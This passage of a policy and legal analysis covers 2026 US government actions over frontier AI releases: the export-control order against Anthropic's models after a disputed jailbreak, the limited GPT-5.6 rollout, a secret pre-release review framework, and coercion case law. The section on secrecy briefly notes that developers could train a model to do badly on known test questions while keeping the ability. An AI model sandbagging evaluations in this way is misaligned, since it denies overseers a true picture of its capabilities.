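Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The testers had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were generally enough to require withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, every frontier developer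 would have to stop releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response did not match what they found. She is the only named outsider known to have read the report, and the government has published no technical assessment.

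Although their language suggests a wider dispute, Sacks and Anthropic agree that officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal and that Anthropic declined because it thought the flaw was minor. They disagree about how serious the flaw was, and seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the testers obtained, while officials were also concerned about the abilities behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none had passed the bar set by Mythos.

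A jailbreak that yields little can be a warning that a better one would yield more, and Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But if that risk is enough reason to withdraw a model, no developer could sell one as capable as Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts say every current model is open to some form of jailbreak and that nobody knows how to prevent this completely. They also cite press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass.

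Hoefer distinguishes two grounds for control that match this dispute. A government can restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The second rule is easier to apply because officials don't have to track every competing model, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it, which Hoefer also gives, is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof may act too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a similar case for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits afterwards.

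The motive for the order remains in dispute. Hegseth celebrated it online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* recorded speculation that the government was singling out the company because of its earlier supply-chain designation. But Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and thought the matter "should be easily resolved", which suggests that the order was not meant to ruin the company. Different officials may have supported the order for different reasons.

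### Who can set off an order

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it had little reason to wish Anthropic harm. It had also reported the flaw to Anthropic, and Jassy may not have expected an export control to follow. The other companies that called are a bigger worry because their names and interests are not public. One might be a rival, or a supplier that would welcome more leverage in a contract negotiation.

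Someone who calls officials to warn of a vulnerability risks little by exaggerating it. The developer may not see the report in time to answer it, and officials who ignore a warning will take the blame if an attack follows. R Street asked whether the government now has a kill switch for every newly discovered vulnerability, no matter who makes the claim.

Officials cannot simply disregard interested parties, because cloud providers, customers and competitors are among those best placed to test a new model. But before issuing an order, officials could have government testers reproduce an interested party's finding and try the same technique on competing models.

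The government says it made its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing unit. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. on Friday, so any new evaluation took about a day at most. Officials may have relied on tests from before the launch, but Reuters' source said those had ended in approval.

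### The provisions behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch regulate exports of sensitive items, including their later movement between or within foreign countries. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The government had therefore controlled intangible items before, although earlier disputes about AI had mostly concerned chips.

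Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. According to Just Security, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular customers in China. Kessler said the letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications require, and he confirmed that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. Commerce can therefore act quickly, without any other department agreeing that the danger is real.

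Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which allows BIS to require a licence when it sees too great a risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item, or will get hold of it through "diversion" from another buyer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered foreign nationals of every country. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. His letter also did not mention hacking or Jassy's warning, according to Gizmodo.

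Commerce has a partial answer in the word "diversion." If Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Canada, and a ban limited to accounts in China would not stop it. But every American-owned online service has the same problem, and the government would still need to show that export law controls what the officer could obtain.

The letter also cited a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This statute suits a new model better than the military-intelligence rule does. But the same section provides for interagency work and public notice when the government identifies such technology. Within a week, four House members asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed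 that process. The word "interim" may allow Commerce to act first and complete the process later.

The deemed-export rule extended the order to foreign nationals inside the United States. It applies when someone releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to one of them. Commerce therefore had to show that letting someone use Fable 5 amounts to releasing it.

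### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

The government's case is easiest to make for the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". Sending a copy to a foreign laboratory would be an export, and giving a foreign engineer in California access to it would probably be a deemed export. The weights were not on the standing control list because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put them there in May 2025. An "is informed" letter was a way to apply export controls to one company's weights without that rule.

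But the weights never left the computers Anthropic was using, so a control on the weights alone would not have affected the public launch. It would have restricted only employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried officials.

Export controls might apply to a model's outputs for a different reason. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. If Fable 5 explained to a user abroad how to build such a tool, the answer might be an export. Anthropic would clearly have released the answer, since the user could read it on the screen.

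This theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick wrote. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or any other controlled item, and the developer can try to filter the rest. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that the filters did not work well enough, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak. The letter named the two models but no outputs or controlled items. According to Harvard Law Review, answers that do not exist yet are at most things a user could potentially obtain, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

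Remote access is the hardest case for the government and the one that affected nearly all of Fable 5's users. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions in which BIS considered similar arrangements. In 2009 BIS decided that a company renting out computing power was not the exporter of whatever technology its customers produced with it. In 2011 it added that such a company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In the 2014 opinion, which is the closest to Fable 5, BIS concluded that letting people use a program in the cloud, without downloading it, was not an export of the software.

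These opinions depend on their facts, and BIS could try to distinguish a powerful AI model from the business software of 2014. The strongest basis for doing so is distillation, in which someone asks a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. An ordinary cloud program does not give its users such a direct way to reproduce its abilities. Commerce could argue that opening Fable 5 to foreigners releases the technology bit by bit. It could also quote Anthropic, which has often warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, distill its models.

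The regulations already deal with a comparable risk in conventional software. Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, a version that people can hardly read. A skilled person can partly recover the source code from object code, with difficulty. The deemed-export rule still covers only source code and expressly excludes object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if sharing object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could extract the source code, sharing a model's answers shouldn't count as one just because someone could use them for distillation.

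If anything, the comparison makes the government's case look stronger than it is, because somebody with the object code has the actual program, whereas distillation produces a different model that imitates the first. The exclusion covers only people inside the United States, though, so Anthropic would have to rely on the cloud opinions for users abroad. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify limits on accounts that send that many, but it is a poor reason to ban a student who asks ten. Lawmakers were still looking for other remedies in October, when *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to have NIST help companies counter the practice.

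Anthropic might also invoke 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts published software from the regulations. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible because Fable 5 was widely available. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that users never receive the model, because a model users never receive is hard to call published. The exemption is even harder to claim for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It would fit downloadable weights far better, so Commerce could have less power over an openly published model than over one that its developer can switch off.

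Specialists reached different conclusions, partly because they wrote at different times. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, read the text and called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API is a programming interface). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might raise a First Amendment problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export law to target mere usage. Under the published rules, the government has a good claim to control the weights, an arguable claim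 to control some outputs and a weak claim to control all remote use.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The members had computer chips in mind. American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere and train its models over the internet. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

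The bill would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. One supporter told the House that this meant people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition lists no countries. It also isn't limited to chips. On a plain reading, it could cover a British user who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, whether that user is in London or New York.

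The vote weakens any claim by Commerce that existing law already covers remote use, because the House would then have had little reason to extend it. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told members that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners trained AI models remotely on American chips. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), an announcement from McCormick's office, said more cautiously that the existing Act did not "explicitly address" remote access. A court might give the vote and these statements limited weight, because a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the meaning of an older law, and legislators sometimes vote to clarify powers that an agency already has.

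The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. After the January vote, the new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it. On June 25, almost two weeks after the Fable order, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

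Enacting the bill would remove much of the doubt about a future order against a hosted model. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items need a licence and for whom. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

### Other powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and direct how it allocates materials, services and facilities. Officials could use it to make a developer serve the military first, and they might indirectly delay a launch by claiming the computers needed for it. The Act also lets the government demand information, and Biden's 2023 order relied on it to require reports from AI developers. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and it does not clearly let the President forbid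 the sale of a finished product. It also limits control over general distribution in the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defence. Chips might meet that test more easily than a model, which a developer can copy at little cost.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It reaches further than export law in one way, since the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. A similar order could cut off a hostile country's access to a model, but the Act would be a poor tool for stopping sales to Americans. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

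The emergency law also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free flow of books, films and similar works. In a lawsuit of June 23, a customer argued that the exception covers Fable 5 and its outputs. But the Treasury's rules protect material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks. A court might therefore treat an answer as a service, in which case the exception would protect less than it appears to.

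Executive Order 13873, from 2019, targets foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. Officials can use the resulting supply-chain rules to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, so they might block American businesses from using a Chinese model. According to Harvard Law Review, the rules are ill-suited to the Fable case because they cover imports and require officials to identify a foreign adversary. The rules would not give the government a sensible basis for stopping an American company from selling its own model to Americans or to customers in allied countries.

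### How a doubtful power still creates leverage

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order and obeyed it the same evening. Ignoring it would have meant risking criminal penalties on an untested legal argument while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls about two and a half weeks later, after the company had worked with Commerce on a security review.

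R Street called the order the same preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed on June 2. That is a fair political complaint, but the disclaimer legally covered only the new review provision and left the older export laws unchanged. Officials could therefore describe the review as voluntary while keeping a separate power to stop a release.

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government had authority to compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June executive order.

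## Requests: voluntary review and limits on who gets a model

Apart from the June order against Anthropic, federal officials influenced the model releases of 2026 mostly by asking. In at least four cases they pressed a developer, without a legal order, to withhold a model from some group of users. They also set up a standing procedure for reviewing new models before release, finished it in August, and kept it secret. Officials call all of this voluntary, while critics call it licensing without a law. Which description is right depends mostly on what a developer could expect if it refused.

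### More users for Mythos Preview

The earliest of these requests came around the end of April, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new organisations and the government, which the company disputed.

The security objection has some merit, because each extra organisation with access gives spies and thieves another place from which they might reach the model. But organisations without access can't use the model to repair their own systems, so limiting the number with access also harms security. The objection about computing power is unrelated to misuse, and is the same one a large customer would make if it wanted priority.

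It is unclear when the objection ended. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations by early June. If the newcomers were on it, most of the expansion went through within about six weeks. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) already described a White House preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on Friday, June 26, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners instead, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards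 were adequate. The source also said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," which suggests a general policy rather than a grievance against one company.

OpenAI had a lower estimate of the danger. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had tested the model on Firefox and Chrome, where it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "Cyber Critical" level of the company's own risk framework. Officials were using a different test, comparing the model with Mythos.

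OpenAI agreed to the request but complained about it in public. Altman's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, began with "Bad news". The company wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" but believed it was the "strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks.

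It is unclear how much say officials had over individual customers. Roytburg and Nolan wrote that the government had to clear customers before they got access, while OpenAI's own post said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. The company described sending names and getting feedback from officials. A company that has just postponed a launch at the government's request would probably not ignore an objection to one of those names.

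CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, 13 days later than planned. OpenAI may have benefited from the delay, since it had said that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before the wider launch. But Altman's message implies that the company had been ready for general release on June 26 without that extra testing.

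A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is accurate as a statement of law, but it is harder to reconcile with what a source told Axios in June, which was that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI's statements establish that officials asked for the limit and that the company gave up an open launch because of it, but only unnamed sources say that officials then approved the wider release.

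### Choosing the first users

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could take part. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and names the government's side of the arrangement as the Gold Eagle programme. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". This was a continuing control over membership, so it has no single launch date from which to count a delay.

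Trump's June order had invited developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The two versions differ on whether a company can add a partner that officials do not want. Anthropic had already done something close to this with Mythos Preview when it went beyond the approved list, and the White House says it threatened export controls over one foreign entity's access. Officials might have tolerated a less worrying addition, but a developer could reasonably conclude that it should ask first.

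Control over the list also gives officials something to offer outsiders. A bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before attackers get similar tools. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, warned that the administration could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. This is a hypothetical, and the group offered no evidence that officials had chosen partners for political reasons.

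### British testers

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models, including Fable 5, before release. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

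A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official justified going first "because they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic, which had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. The request apparently set no fixed period, so the British testers would wait as long as the American tests took.

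The security case for this order of testing is that a new model might be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software, so the government has reason to want its own systems repaired before more people have access. But the British institute is one of the few expert bodies outside the companies that look for ways around a model's safeguards. If it gets a model later, the developer has less time before launch to fix the problems the institute finds, or may launch without its results.

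The request also fits the sequence in the June order, under which the US government may see a model before "other trusted partners" do. Conner's October list of matters that the administration had not explained included whether an allied government can be one of those partners.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

The standing review grew out of the Commerce Department testers' existing agreements with developers. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the testers access to major new models before and after public release. By May 2026, when three more developers signed up, Commerce had renegotiated those two agreements to reflect the Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about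 the tests or cover every frontier developer.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the full leaked text of the order that Trump declined to sign in May. According to Politico, David Sacks had told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could help China catch up, and that the industry feared a voluntary scheme would eventually become mandatory. Politico also reported a simpler explanation, that the top chief executives could not get to Washington for the ceremony. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign.

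The May draft already contained the disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which evidently did not reassure Sacks or the companies he spoke for. Before Trump signed the order on June 2, the White House cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. The draft had named only the director of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

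Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not count toward the threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners.

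The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then spent two weeks with partners, ordinary customers would get the model 44 days after the government did. The developer might lose much less than 44 days if it could run its own tests during that time.

The order sets no passing standard, no deadline for an official answer and no penalty for a developer that declines review. On the text alone, such a developer can release its model. But section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give to agencies, including Commerce's power over exports. It also gives no party a right to enforce the order in court. A company that believed officials had made the review compulsory could not sue based on Trump's disclaimer alone and would need to rely on some other law.

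The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models or 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also thought participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that hostile actors might target the sensitive details held in federal systems. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) told developers they faced an immediate decision about "whether, when and on what terms to participate". It expected agency rulemaking on the criteria, which would normally have been public, but officials worked them out in private with selected companies.

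### The August framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. Three days later, officials presented it at the White House to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. On the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Axios later reported that officials had shared a draft and that industry had sent back edits. Both reports could be true if the draft left out the final terms or went to a different set of people.

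The text of the signed order is available, but the framework is known only through people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account and is the source for most of the last column below.

| | June order (published text) | August framework (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
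| Officials in charge | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies and offices carry out the review |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day period before release |
| Stage of the model | Under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
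| Open models | No mention | Excluded |
| Developer declines | No stated consequence | No known consequence |

Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. One source told Axios that officials were in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic can accept that because their best models clearly qualify. A developer just behind them has to guess, and officials can change their minds about which models they want to see. "National security risk" might also cover more than the hacking abilities in Trump's order.

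Asking for models that are nearly ready for release makes technical sense, because testers want to examine the safeguards that the released model will have. It also means the review happens when delay is most expensive for the developer. If officials also reviewed an earlier version, the company would have more time to fix a problem or argue about it.

The limit on employees' access could make the review even more burdensome for developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads it as applying to the developer's own staff, who might have to stop using the model while the government tests it. The company would then lose some of the benefit of internal use, but the limit would also reduce the risks of that use. The reported wording is short, and it is unclear how far the limit goes.

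Officials appear not to have published the framework by early December. According to CBS News, it was still unavailable on September 10. It remained so on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described continued demands for answers from the administration, and Conner confirmed a week later that it had not been released. *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (MLex, 2026) reported that a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the White House in August for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". That question is broader than the framework, which might not describe all the informal requests.

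### Why open models are outside the review

Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release would be especially useful for open models, but the framework excludes them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to Politico. They add that open models did not yet match the top American products.

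Many of the best open models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen, also come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who follows AI policy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." He expected the administration to deal with Chinese models through separate limits on access and government purchasing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw another motive and told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

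The exemption may protect American developers of open models less than it seems to. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. Officials could still ask a developer to wait before publishing the weights, and a private framework cannot cancel Commerce's export powers. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day review would have some reason to choose an open release. If many did so, the review would lead to more of the most capable models being released in the form that is hardest to control.

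### Could a developer have refused?

The term "de facto licensing" fits only if developers had little real choice about waiting for clearance. No order covered GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could lawfully have released it to everyone on June 26. But Commerce could have sent the company an "is informed" letter the same day. Two weeks earlier, it had sent one to Anthropic within hours of asking the company to withdraw Fable 5.

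Even if the legal basis was weak, that would have helped OpenAI little, because a court would probably have needed more than 13 days to decide the matter. Accepting a short preview was therefore less harmful to the company than risking a shutdown of unknown length. Kessler's remark in July about his bureau's "tools" made the threat more explicit.

A developer that refused might also have lost government business. TechTarget warned that companies with federal contracts might need to take part in the review as an "unofficial requirement". A source familiar with the August discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces". A company can want that for ordinary commercial reasons, without being threatened.

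OpenAI probably took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress considers this certain, but it does not establish why OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the June 12 order. It may also have wanted government customers, or worried about being blamed if somebody used the model in an attack soon after an official warning. No developer is known to have refused a request to limit a launch and gone ahead anyway, so the consequences can only be inferred. The closest case is Anthropic's refusal over Fable 5, but there officials were asking it to withdraw a model already on sale.

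People with very different politics have adopted the licensing label. Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October piece that uses the term, so those two are not independent opinions. But Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In Fortune, Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, similarly described an "informal" regime with "no consistent rules". The journalist Timothy B. Lee had wondered whether officials were singling out Anthropic, but in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the request to OpenAI that they were not.

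The label fits only closed models with hacking abilities close to those of Mythos. Their developers had good reason to expect trouble if they launched over an official objection, and the companies known to have received requests mostly complied. Open models are outside the framework, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be too.

A licensing law would also normally let developers apply under known criteria, get a decision by a set date and appeal it, none of which this arrangement offers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system that emerged in June "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. The review completed in August could partly answer that complaint by moving the government's tests before the launch. But officials can keep asking for more as long as there are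 no agreed criteria for ending the review. On the other hand, launching without a licence would plainly break a licensing law, whereas here the launch would be lawful and Commerce would have to justify any order.

### Secrecy and the largest developers

Smaller developers were mostly absent from the talks about the framework. On September 9, more than two dozen groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry.

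Voluntary review could put newcomers and small developers at a disadvantage. A large developer that attended the August briefing can plan its launch around what it heard and call an official it has already met, while a newcomer doesn't know whether its model qualifies or whom to ask. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Customers could add to the disadvantage by treating a completed government review as a mark of safety. In Nolan's account, small and open-model developers said they feared that buyers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved".

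The large companies also bear most of the burden, though. They must hand over finished models and wait up to 30 days, while a smaller rival with a less capable model can launch when it likes. Nolan notes that the exclusion of open models could help companies trying to catch up. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to a developer about to reach the frontier with a closed model. That developer may suddenly face the same review as OpenAI while knowing less about how the review works. Few companies are in that position at any one time, but they are the most likely to give the leaders new competition.

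Security justifies keeping some of the framework secret. A published hacking test would show foreign intelligence services what the NSA looks for and might reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the known questions while keeping the underlying ability. Trump's order therefore classifies the test, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says some secrecy may be unavoidable. Companies also want confidentiality, because a review can expose a model's weaknesses and details of its design.

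None of this explains why officials should hide which office a developer must contact, how long each stage lasts or who makes the decision. The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions and asked for the standards, requirements and structure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on a model's computing power or capabilities, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review. A computing threshold would miss some efficient models and catch some harmless ones, so officials would have to update it often.

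Publication would also change the bargaining between officials and the companies already in the review. At present, a developer that thinks officials are asking for too much cannot point to a public standard and show that its model meets it. It also cannot easily find out whether a rival got better terms unless the rival or someone in government discloses them. Officials can therefore present an unusual demand as routine, and the company may have no way to check.

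## When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade a company but forbids them to threaten it in order to suppress speech. A developer that sued over a delayed launch would therefore have to show that officials threatened it and that the threat restricted speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing an AI model is speech. A developer may have a better case if officials were punishing it for something it said. Anthropic has made that argument against the Pentagon, with mixed results.

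### Bantam Books

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to keep unsuitable reading away from young people. The commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also gave the lists to local police, who visited distributors to ask what they had done about them. One large distributor stopped selling the listed titles, although no court had found them obscene.

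In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), four publishers sued, and the state replied that its commission only gave advice. The commission did lack the "power to apply formal legal sanctions", as quoted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA*. But the Supreme Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because few people would ignore an official's hint that they might face prosecution. An office that cannot punish anyone can therefore still coerce a company if the company has good reason to expect punishment from another part of the government.

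### The regulator and the gun group

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the closest precedent for a regulator offering leniency in return for an unrelated favour. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies her department supervised, and some of the policies broke state law. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that she began investigating those companies in 2017. In February 2018, about two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London.

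The NRA's complaint alleged that Vullo raised violations at Lloyd's that had nothing to do with the NRA. She allegedly told Lloyd's executives that her department would be less interested in pursuing the violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. That April she sent guidance encouraging insurers and banks to review and perhaps end their ties with such groups. Three companies later settled with her department, paying more than $13 million in total. They also promised not to provide insurance programmes for the NRA to offer its members, according to Independent Women's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Government Officials Can't Coerce Businesses* (2024).

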